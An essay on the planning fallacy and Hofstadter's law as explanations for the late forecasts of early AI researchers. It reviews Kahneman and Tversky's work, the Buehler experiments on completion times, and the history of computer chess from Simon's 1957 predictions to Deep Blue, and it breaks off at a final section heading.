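# The planning fallacy, Hofstadter's law and the late schedules of early AI

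## The planning fallacy and what it would predict about early AI

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go to plan despite knowing that similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). It is one possible explanation for the failed forecasts of early artificial intelligence (AI). From the late 1950s onwards, some of the ablest people in the field predicted when machines would be able to do certain things, and the dates they gave were too early, sometimes by decades.

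In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) collects several of these dates. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, declared in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he confidently expected laboratories to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. A few years after that, Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said "AI was harder than we thought" at the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop.

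McCarthy's remark doesn't explain why researchers had thought it easier. Perhaps people misjudge all large projects this way, in which case the same researchers would probably have been late building a bridge. Or perhaps something about machine intelligence misled them. Both could be true, and then the question is how much of the delay each accounts for.

### Singular and distributional information

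The planning fallacy takes up only a couple of pages in the 1977 report, which Kahneman and Tversky wrote for the Advanced Research Projects Agency of the US Department of Defense and published in revised form in 1979. Most of the report deals with ways of correcting experts' estimates. Kahneman and Tversky start by distinguishing two kinds of information a forecaster can have: singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, and distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, the style and the plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. For a project, the singular information is the list of steps, the people available and the difficulties they expect, and the distributional information is how long comparable projects have taken.

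Kahneman and Tversky argue that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to distributional information. They note that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. They call working from the components of the problem at hand the "internal approach", and treating the problem as one of many the "external approach". They attribute the planning fallacy to people using the internal approach when they plan.

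The names have since changed. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, use "inside view" for a prediction based on plans and scenarios, and its counterpart is now called the "outside view". *Inside Outside View*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, gives an example. Someone who thinks they can do 20% of a job per day forecasts five days, which is the inside view. If they finished all their earlier jobs just before the deadline, and this one is due in 30 days, the outside view is 30 days. People now use both terms more loosely, but in the strict sense an outside view needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose outcomes the forecaster actually uses.

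The error is odd because the forecaster often has the relevant record available. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes academics who carry home a full briefcase every Friday, sure that they will finish all the work in it, though they know they never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. People can make an optimistic forecast about a particular task while holding a pessimistic general belief about such tasks.

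Kahneman and Tversky suggest some reasons why forecasters leave out the record of past cases. Knowing a case well or being deeply involved in it makes it look unique. The wording of the question also matters. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop breaks the total into components, while an expert asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget is more likely to think of other products and their overruns. By this reasoning, a research field whose members believed their work was unprecedented would be badly placed to take an outside view.

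### Many small risks, and the margin added for them

Kahneman and Tversky use a building project to explain why the inside view should produce estimates that are too short, rather than estimates that simply scatter. The building will be finished on time only if the materials arrive when they should, nobody strikes, the weather is normal, and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur may be large.

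They give no figures, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose that a schedule depends on twenty conditions, that each has a 95% chance of holding, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that all of them hold is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so the project has a 64% chance of meeting at least one disturbance. With conditions that are 99% safe the chance of a clean run is still only 82%, and with conditions that are 90% safe it drops to 12%. (Independence is a simplification. If the same bad winter delays both the concrete and the roof, failures cluster, and the chance of a clean run is somewhat higher.) A planner who checks the conditions one at a time finds nothing wrong with any of them. Nor do the surprises cancel out: a strike adds months, while the absence of a strike takes nothing off a schedule that assumed there would be none.

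People have poor intuitions about such chains. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was to draw a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag that was 90% red. A significant majority preferred the second bet, though its chance of winning was slightly lower, at 48% against 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them, here the 90%, and do not move far enough away from it.

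Anchoring also explains why it helps so little to add a margin for delays, or "slippage factor", to the first estimate. Kahneman and Tversky say that such margins are rarely adequate, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original one. Even an arbitrary starting number has this effect. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

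Suppose a cautious manager adds three months to a twelve-month plan. If similar projects have taken three years, the new schedule is still twenty-one months too short. The margin was too small because the manager based it on how long the work felt likely to take. Hofstadter's law, a 1979 joke that things take longer than you expect even when you allow for the law, describes much the same trap.

### Unknown unknowns

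In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman looks back on a textbook project he led in the 1970s and puts the main blame on what he calls "unknown unknowns", after the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. These are obstacles that the forecaster has not thought of and so cannot allow for one by one, unlike strikes or bad weather, which any builder could name in advance. Kahneman argues that most of the ways a plan can fail are too improbable to anticipate, but that in a big project something will very likely go wrong.

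His own examples (divorces, illnesses, trouble coordinating with bureaucracies) show that the distinction is not sharp. Everyone on his team knew that people fall ill, but they could not foresee which of many such events would affect them, or when. A kind of obstacle that nobody has yet identified is a purer case of the unforeseeable, and probably a more important one in research.

The distinction matters because the two errors need different remedies. If planners give a known difficulty too little weight, they could correct the error within the inside view by estimating more carefully. If they omit a difficulty altogether, they need the outside view, which corrects for omissions at least on average because the durations of past projects include all their delays, whether or not anyone identified the causes.

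There is some experimental evidence that people do not notice what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into categories. They varied the diagrams and asked people how likely the various failures were. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Splitting one branch of a diagram into two also made it seem more important. Starting a car is very different from building a thinking machine, but if the findings carry over, people would allow too little time for vision when a research plan gave it a single line, and would think the plan complete when it left vision out.

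In a historical case, therefore, lateness alone cannot show which failing occurred. Telling the failings apart requires knowing what the forecasters wrote beforehand about the difficulties they expected.

### Project estimates and field forecasts

One reason for caution in applying this to AI is that the planning fallacy is about people's own plans. A project estimate is a date people give for finishing work they are about to do themselves. Simon's twenty-year prediction was a field forecast, which gives a date for when someone, not necessarily the forecaster, will reach a stated result. He had no schedule for mechanising all human work, with steps that could slip, and his date depended on people he had never met and methods that did not yet exist.

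A project finishes on time only if all its conditions are met, but a field reaches a result if any one of its groups succeeds. Twenty independent groups with a 5% chance each have a 64% chance that at least one will succeed. Tversky and Kahneman found that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen and overestimate the chance that all of them will, because in both cases their estimates stay too close to the probability of a single event. The underestimate alone would make forecasts for a field too late, so we can't assume that they err in the same direction as forecasts for a project. They might in the case of early AI, because the pioneers were forecasting the field they worked in and may well have extended an inside view of their own programs to all the work that remained.

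The other reason for caution comes from the 1977 report itself. Kahneman and Tversky say that some prediction problems are essentially unique because they have little or no distributional information, such as predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia will be found. They write that the expert must rely exclusively on singular information in such problems. Predicting the date of human-level AI looks like a similar problem. If the planning fallacy is the neglect of distributional data, someone who had no such data cannot, strictly speaking, have committed it.

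This objection weakens with time, because the record of AI forecasts that one could neglect grew from almost nothing in 1960 to fifteen years' worth by the mid-1970s. It also weakens if one accepts a broader reference class. Kahneman and Tversky recommend changing the unit when cases look too different to compare, for instance from the cost of a project to its percentage overrun. Someone in 1960 could have asked how accurate predicted dates for hard technical results had generally been, though a reasonable person could have judged that class too different from AI to be informative.

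Where distributional data really are missing, Kahneman and Tversky predict overconfidence instead. If people are 98% sure that a range contains the true value, the value should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In the studies they cite, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. But the true value can fall on either side of a range that is too narrow, so overconfidence by itself would make AI results arrive surprisingly early about as readily as surprisingly late. It therefore cannot replace the planning fallacy as an explanation of lateness.

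### What the general explanation predicts

If the planning fallacy accounts for most of the late schedules in early AI, four things should be true of the record.

If the planning fallacy explains AI's late schedules, other fields should show errors of similar size. Kahneman and Tversky cite engineers who underestimated how long repairs to power stations would take. Buehler and colleagues cite the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open early in 1963. It opened, scaled down, in 1973, after roughly sixteen years instead of six. AI forecasts should be compared with others by this ratio of actual to predicted time. If the ratios for AI are much larger, something besides the planning fallacy must account for the difference.

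People should also forecast their own work less accurately than other people's. Buehler and colleagues reason that an onlooker knows little about someone else's plans, so relies on that person's track record, and has less motive to excuse it. In their experiments, onlookers erred towards pessimism. We would therefore expect AI researchers to have given earlier dates for their own programs than colleagues and outsiders did. Forecasts that outsiders merely repeated from the researchers don't test this.

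The planning fallacy predicts that forecasters will learn little from missed dates. People tend to blame a miss on causes that were external, temporary and specific to the occasion. The academic with the briefcase blames a visit from the in-laws for the unfinished work, and expects to finish this weekend because they are away. Slow feedback also makes learning harder. Kahneman and Tversky single out weather forecasters as an exception to overconfidence, because they repeatedly make the same kind of prediction and soon see the result. Someone who makes twenty-year AI forecasts sees perhaps one or two results in a career. If researchers did lengthen their forecasts after missing a date, that would count against the general explanation.

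The planning fallacy also implies that results should rarely arrive ahead of schedule. It only makes estimates too optimistic, so a record with many results ahead of their predicted dates would be hard to reconcile with it. This prediction is firm for project estimates, but it applies to forecasts about the field only to the extent that the forecaster was extrapolating from a plan.

The rival explanations rest on features of AI and of the people who paid for it. Mitchell argues that researchers misjudged which abilities are hard because people use perception and common sense without effort and so don't notice how complex they are. She also describes the "first-step fallacy", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's term, borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for treating any early success as progress along a continuous road to full intelligence. A third explanation is the incentive to make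 promises, which AI shares with every field that needs backers. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, accepts the psychology of the planning fallacy but thinks its proponents underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. The incentive explanation is hard to separate from the planning fallacy because both predict late results in many fields and few early ones. The best evidence that incentives are not the full explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's observation that people often underestimate durations and costs even when they are penalized for it.

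## The curriculum project and the experiments on completion times

In 1976 Kahneman was leading a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. As Kahneman tells it, the team included several experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings they had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. One Friday, as an exercise, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

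He then asked Fox how long other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox could think of quite a few such teams. About 40% had never finished, and he could recall none of the rest taking less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and then carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left the team and the country. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

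Fox already knew these statistics when he wrote down an estimate much like everyone else's, but he hadn't connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own. On a strict reading, he was the only person in the room who committed the planning fallacy, because the others didn't know the record they were neglecting. They had based their estimates on the two chapters already written, which were easier than the later ones. They had an expert in the room, but someone asked him only because the conversation happened to lead there.

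The story is weak evidence. Fox gave his figures from memory, on the spot, and Kahneman himself calls the match between the forecast and the eight years a fluke. The 40% failure rate is at least as interesting as the seven to ten years. Nobody on the team had considered that they might fail, and asking people when a project will finish tends to make them overlook that possibility.

### Theses and weekly tasks

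Buehler and colleagues found little psychological research on the error when they began, and tested it in five studies. For Study 1 they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

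The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but their theses took an average of 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best estimate. Only 48.7% finished even by their worst-case date, so their worst case was about the same as the typical outcome. The averages slightly understate how late the students were, because they leave out four who still hadn't submitted when the records stopped two semesters later.

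Still, the students' predictions had a correlation of .77 with their actual completion times (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none), so students who expected to take longer generally did. Forecasts can put cases in roughly the right order even if nearly all the predicted dates are too early. If early AI forecasts were like this, the order in which researchers expected results would deserve more trust than the dates they gave.

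Students also underestimated how long more ordinary tasks than a thesis would take. In Study 2, the experimenters asked 104 students to name a school task and another task that they meant to finish within the week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. The school tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and the others took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students had been about 70% to 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but they met only 37.1% of them for school tasks and 42.5% for the others. Some of the students had been told that the experimenters would check the accuracy of the predictions, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. This is decent evidence that the error can occur without a wish to impress or any other incentive to promise too much, though it doesn't show how much such incentives add when a laboratory needs a grant.

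Deadlines affected when the students finished much more than when they predicted they would finish. The 62 students with an outside deadline for their school task had an average of 12.9 days to complete it. They predicted they would take 5.9 days on average, and they took 11.0. Most finished later than they had predicted but still met the deadline.

### Connecting the past with the prediction

In Study 3, Buehler and colleagues examined what people think about when they predict. They left 78 students alone with a tape recorder and had them say every thought aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the project, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past experience. Most of the thoughts about past experience were memories of finishing on time. Memories of past trouble made up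 about 1%.

The students then recalled one time when they had finished later than they predicted and one time when a friend had done the same. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for their friend's.

The recordings fit Kahneman and Tversky's account well, but they don't show that neglecting the past causes the optimism. Students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned past experience than students who finished late. Such mentions were so rare that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

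Study 4 was a more direct test. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline in one or two weeks, and the computer secretly logged when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments and were told to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then applied this to the tutorial by working out the date on which they would finish if they behaved as usual and writing a plausible story, based on past experience, in which that happened.

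| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Connected it with the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |

Recalling past assignments made essentially no difference to students' predictions. They wrote that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish this assignment much earlier. Connecting the past with the task removed the average bias, which is the result people usually cite, but the typical error stayed the same size. Some students had become too pessimistic, which offset the predictions of those who were still too optimistic.

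There are two further reasons for caution about this result. The successful instruction made people imagine a slow scenario as well as consult their history, and Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario alone might have produced the result. The students' history was also a poor guide, because they finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they finished similar work. Predictions copied from that remembered record would have been too pessimistic.

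### Predictions by onlookers

In Study 5, another 123 students each predicted when one of the unprompted students from Study 4 would finish the tutorial. All these observers saw the deadline and that student's own prediction. Some also saw the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, some saw the student's report of past completion times, and some saw both.

The people doing the task predicted that it would take 5.5 days, but it took 6.8, 1.3 days longer. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was 1.7 too many, so they were no more accurate overall. Of the observers, 48.0% considered the person's past, compared with 2.4% of those doing the task. The observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible obstacles.

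Looking at the record seems to be only part of the reason outsiders are more cautious, because observers who saw only the person's optimistic plans, and nothing of the record, still predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people predicting their own times were working out how to get the assignment done, while observers were judging whether somebody else's claim was credible.

This suggests that a sceptical colleague or outside reviewer would have given later dates than the AI researchers did, even with no better information, but not that those dates would have been more accurate.

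### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a procedure for combining the inside and outside views in 1977, using the sales of a book as their main example. An analyst takes an expert through five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Find or estimate how outcomes in that class are distributed. Suppose that such books sell 4,000 copies on average.
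3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate of this particular case. The expert says 12,000.
4. Assess how predictable such outcomes are, as a correlation between predictions and results. The expert believes they could say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation by doubling it and subtracting one, which gives .6.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average, keeping only that fraction of the distance between them.

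The corrected forecast is therefore

$$4{,}000 + 0.6 \times (12{,}000 - 4{,}000) = 8{,}800$$

If sales were completely unpredictable, the correlation would be zero and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000, whereas the expert's forecast of 12,000 would need no adjustment if sales were perfectly predictable.

The procedure corrects estimates that are too extreme, which is a different fault from being too short. The thesis students took 55.5 days on average but predicted 33.9, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was .77. With these figures, the formula gives a corrected average of 38.9 days, which is still more than two weeks too short. The formula gives the estimates more weight when the correlation is high, but the correlation stays just as high when everybody is too optimistic by the same amount. Fixing a shared bias requires correcting the average error itself.

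Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion to predict percentage overruns instead of absolute costs comes closer to doing this. It is also the basic idea of reference class forecasting, in which planners of public works look up how far comparable finished projects overran and raise their own estimate to match. The alternative is to keep replacing one inside view with another. Macquarie University's *About time* (2025) gives the example of a public swimming pool in North Sydney, where work began in March 2021 and was due to finish in late 2022. The builders missed a revised deadline of July 2024, and by April 2025 the pool was expected to open in late 2025.

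Step two is harder for long-range forecasts because, according to Kahneman and Tversky, directly relevant data are always missing when the outcomes lie in the distant future. They recommend using data from neighbouring fields. To forecast England's share of the world market in a new kind of urban transport in the year 2000, they would start with its share across many advanced technologies and adjust for the trend. They concede that their procedure will almost never predict an outcome outside the range of past experience, but argue that a fallible forecaster can predict the few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. Forecasters who applied the procedure to AI would have dismissed most false promises of a breakthrough, and probably the genuine ones too.

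They said that no one had systematically evaluated the procedure, and offered it as a suggestion for better practice. Study 4 tested something related but much looser, and found that it reduced bias but did not improve accuracy.

### Later reviews and replications

Later research has confirmed that people often underestimate how long tasks will take, but not that they do so in all settings. *Backward planning*, which Buehler co-wrote, lists a series of studies that found the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks. *From Origami to Software Development*, a broader review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), found underestimates more often than overestimates in studies from engineering and management, but not in studies from psychology. *Self-regulation of time* (2022) reported that there was still no agreement on whether people tend to underestimate or overestimate.

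Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen complain that many of them fail to separate performance time (how many hours a task takes) from completion time (the date it is finished). Buehler and colleagues studied completion dates. Their tutorial took about an hour, so students who finished a day or more late must have misjudged mainly when they would do it, not how much work it involved. Laboratory studies of performance time use short tasks that people do immediately, which leaves little room for that kind of delay.

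Studies often find that people overestimate how long small tasks will take and underestimate large ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen argue that this could partly be a statistical artefact. Suppose someone estimates ten similar jobs at ten hours each, and by luck five take six hours and five take fourteen. The estimates are right on average, but if a researcher sorts the jobs by how long they took, every short job looks overestimated and every long one underestimated. A historian of AI who collected forecasts for problems that turned out to be famously hard would likewise find a strong bias towards optimism, even if the field's forecasts had been right on average.

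Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (2018) points out that the standard account assumes people know how long past tasks took and ignore it. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014) argues that people may underestimate future tasks because they remember past ones inaccurately, and notes that correcting those memories is one of the few interventions that have improved accuracy as well as reducing bias. If this is right, an outside view should rest on written records, because asking people to recall similar projects could just reproduce the error. Fox did recall similar projects accurately, but other people had carried them out.

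Experienced professionals can do much better than students, at least on work they repeat often. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room*, Katt, Tawfik and colleagues (2021) asked nine surgeons at one institution for time estimates for 759 operations. The surgeons underestimated the total time in the operating room by 17.3%, but showed no significant bias in estimating their own operating time. The average error in their estimates of operating time also fell from 13.6 minutes to 10.9. The total includes preparation and other work that surgeons don't do themselves, so the bias appeared in the part of the job they had less control over. Someone who estimates the length of their own experiments well may still badly misjudge how long a programme will take when it depends on other groups.

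The remedies have a mixed record. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students could overcome the planning fallacy by listing reasons why they might do poorly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and failed. Their study was only a conference poster, and it concerns one remedy rather than the planning fallacy itself, but it is a reason not to assume that the other remedies work.

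The most recent review, by Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025), in *Time's Influence*, searched two databases and kept 25 empirical studies of the planning fallacy. The remedies it lists include feedback about earlier durations, advice from other people, planning backwards from the goal, and linking past experience to the present task. It also lists breaking a task into components and making detailed, concrete plans. These two remedies seem to conflict with the view of Kahneman and Tversky, who blamed the error on attention to the details of a plan. The two views are compatible if more detail helps with known difficulties but not with unknown unknowns.

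### From weeks to decades

In these studies of completion dates, people consistently underestimated how long the work would take, but by varying amounts. The theses took 1.6 times as long as predicted, the weekly tasks about 1.8 times, the tutorial 1.2 times and the curriculum about 4 times. Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would do any human work within 20 years. The ratio for the theses would move that date from 1980 to about 1993, and the ratio for the curriculum would move it to 2040. Since the general human tendency to underestimate is compatible with both dates, we can't use it to infer much about how late AI should have been.

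The habits of thought seem more likely than the numbers to carry over from students to researchers. There's no obvious reason why people who think mostly about their plans for an essay would think differently about their plans for a program, or why a researcher would be better than a student at treating past delays as part of a pattern. The problem may be even worse for events further in the future. Gülüm Taş and colleagues cite evidence that people think about distant events more abstractly, and that this makes them more confident in their predictions.

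The causes of delay are less comparable. The students knew how to do their tasks, and nearly all the thesis writers eventually finished. Many also had a deadline, which limited how late they could be. A research field has no such deadline, and its problem may need a method that nobody has invented. The curriculum team is a closer match, since its work took years and a large share of similar teams gave up, but its delays came from illness, divorce and bureaucracy, not from doubt about whether anyone could write a textbook. The experiments mostly measured people who misjudged when they would finish work they understood, and it's much less clear that the results apply to people who misjudged what the work was.

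## Computer chess from 1957 to 1997 and the origin of Hofstadter's law

In computer chess, we can separate misjudging how long known work will take from misjudging what the work is, two errors that are usually mixed together. The goal of beating the world champion stayed the same for forty years, tournament ratings measured how close programs had come, and several people predicted when a program would succeed.

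Herbert Simon gave the best-known date on 14 November 1957, in an address at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first programs that solved problems by rules of thumb, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

### Four predictions for 1967

Their subject was the limits of operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. It worked on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known and feasible computation. Most of what executives decide is not like that. Simon and Newell claimed that they now had the elements of a theory of "heuristic" problem solving, which would let computers use something like human judgment where no practical algorithm existed. The economics blog Conversable Economist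 reproduces long extracts, including the four predictions. Within ten years:

1. a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

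Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", and described most of them. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which "a competent judge" had told him was aesthetically interesting. One machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers". For chess, he could say only that several computers had been programmed with the rudiments.

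He said he based the predictions on these developments and on the speed of research. This is an inside view of a whole field, in which the forecaster looks at how fast the existing work arrived and assumes the rest will arrive at the same pace.

None of the four had clearly come true by November 1967. The chess prediction took until May 1997, almost four times as long as Simon had allowed. For the theorem, the earliest strong candidate is probably the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, which a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. That also took almost four times as long, and the program had not discovered the theorem, since people had supplied the conjecture. The music prediction has no clear date because it depends on which critics one asks. In the 1980s and 1990s the composer David Cope's programs wrote pieces in the manner of Bach and Chopin that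 impressed some listeners and annoyed others. The psychology prediction did best. By the late 1960s many psychologists were describing thought as information processing, and some wrote their theories as programs, though most never did.

Other experts objected immediately. The mathematician Richard Bellman opened his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) with a "Principle of Optimism" for forecasters: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarized his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered the three charges in turn.

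Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs, says he laughed at the prediction. In a memoir reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he explains that he had read about the program behind it. The program had never played a tournament game, it had shown serious weaknesses against people billed as champions of various kinds, and he saw nothing in it that resembled master play. Berliner wrote this decades later, and his memory was imperfect (he puts the speech in 1956 and describes it as a presidential inauguration). But if he did think so at the time, he doubted the date using only an inside view, based on his knowledge of chess rather than statistics about past forecasts. The planning fallacy involves neglecting the record of similar cases, but here the details of the case itself should have been enough to cause doubt.

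### Simon's defence

Simon did not retract the predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where he had published the chess forecast. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon replies that in the equivalent position he would make the four predictions again, for the same reasons, and adds in brackets: "Some people never seem to learn." He also calls the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology".

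The email doesn't explain in what sense they had succeeded, beyond advising Rapaport to read the whole article. Berliner reports that Simon defended such predictions in conversation by saying that they matter to science because they galvanize a field towards important goals. Simon would mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight.

If that was his purpose in 1957, he gave the ten-year figure partly to get people to work on the problem, and the error is weaker evidence about his judgment. But someone who had missed a date by thirty years might also say this afterwards, and the 1957 text presents the predictions as conclusions from evidence. I don't think we can now tell whether this was his purpose at the time or a later justification.

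### The strength of programs, 1957 to 1997

Chess suits this kind of history because players have numerical ratings. A history of computer chess in Dr. Dobb's proposes using them to measure how far AI still is from its objectives, and notes that Simon and later John McCarthy called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Under the usual Elo system, a player whose rating is $d$ points above the opponent's should score on average

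$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human players between about 800, for a beginner, and 2,882, the highest rating on record.

| Year | Program | Result | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | Played complete games | Beginner |
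| 1967 | Mac Hack | Entered human tournaments | 1,500 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Lost a match to an international master, winning one game | 2,000 |
| 1983 | Belle | Reached master level | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Beat a grandmaster in a tournament | 2,550 |
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Lost to Garry Kasparov, 4–2 | 2,650 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat Kasparov, 3½–2½ | 2,850 |

The ratings are only roughly comparable because American and international scales differ. Deep Blue never played enough rated games to earn a rating, so its two figures are estimates calculated from its match scores against Kasparov, using a rating of just under 2,800 for him. Each match had only six games, a very small sample, so the jump of 200 points in a year is partly noise.

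Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote the 1957 program. Richard Greenblatt wrote Mac Hack at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and students at Northwestern University developed the Chess series from 1968 onwards. Bell Laboratories built Belle, a machine with special chess circuits. It was the first machine to play at master level, according to *A history of chess computing and a look into the future*, from the Delancey UK Schools' Chess Challenge. Deep Thought, which began at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, but Kasparov easily won both games against it the next year. Its designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov on 11 May 1997. Hoekenga takes that date as the starting point for a study of what the match meant in *Mind over Machine*.

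AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at chess. That is longer than the forty years from Simon's speech to Deep Blue's victory, because a machine can win one close match before it is reliably better than every human.

By 1979 these figures could have supported a decent forecast. A straight line through the ratings of Mac Hack in 1967 and Chess 4.7 in 1978 rises about 45 points a year. It reaches 2,700 in 1993, four years before Deep Blue won; Anatoly Karpov, the champion in 1979, was rated roughly 2,700. But it's easy to pick a successful method after the fact. A line drawn in 1967 from a beginner's 800 in 1957 to Mac Hack's 1,500 would have reached 2,700 in 1984, thirteen years too early.

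### David Levy's bet

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He later recalled that the bet started at a party in Edinburgh, where he had just beaten McCarthy at chess and McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within a decade. The stakes began at £500 and rose to £1,250 as other AI researchers joined, including Donald Michie and Seymour Papert.

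For most of the ten years, until 1977, there seemed to be no point in a formal challenge because no program was good enough, Levy writes in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Then Chess 4.5 began to do well. Levy played its successor, Chess 4.7, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto in 1978 and won by 3½ to 1½. The program's one win was still notable because Levy was an international master.

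McCarthy and the others probably thought they were more likely than not to win, since anyone who accepts an even bet to make money must think so. But Levy did not lose a match to a program until Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, twenty-one years after the bet. The bet is better evidence of sincere belief than a speech, because the researchers had to pay if they were wrong. It isn't conclusive, since a few hundred pounds was little compared with a research grant, and a public show of confidence might have been worth the money.

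Levy was judging other people's plans and, like the observers in the tutorial experiment, was more cautious than the planners but too pessimistic. In a 1976 book on computer chess, he speculated that no program would become an international master before the end of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Twelve years later, Deep Thought was playing at grandmaster strength. Kasparov made a similar mistake in 1988, when he dismissed the idea that a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year.

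### Whether people kept saying "ten years"

There is less evidence than popular accounts suggest that AI researchers repeatedly promised a computer chess champion within ten years. Simon's address is a clear published case. The 1968 bet also had a ten-year limit, but it was about beating Levy, who was well below the world's best players. If McCarthy thought that beating Levy might take most of a decade, he presumably expected beating the champion to take longer.

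Much of the remaining evidence is recollection. Berliner and George Baylor, a student of Simon's who worked on chess programs, both remember the same ten-year forecast, Simon's. Baylor writes that Simon "was stuck with his prediction" and that "it took 40." When people repeat a single forecast for decades, others can easily come to believe that many researchers made it. Other researchers probably did say "ten years" in conversation, but the dated sources don't show that they did so habitually.

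### Hofstadter's law

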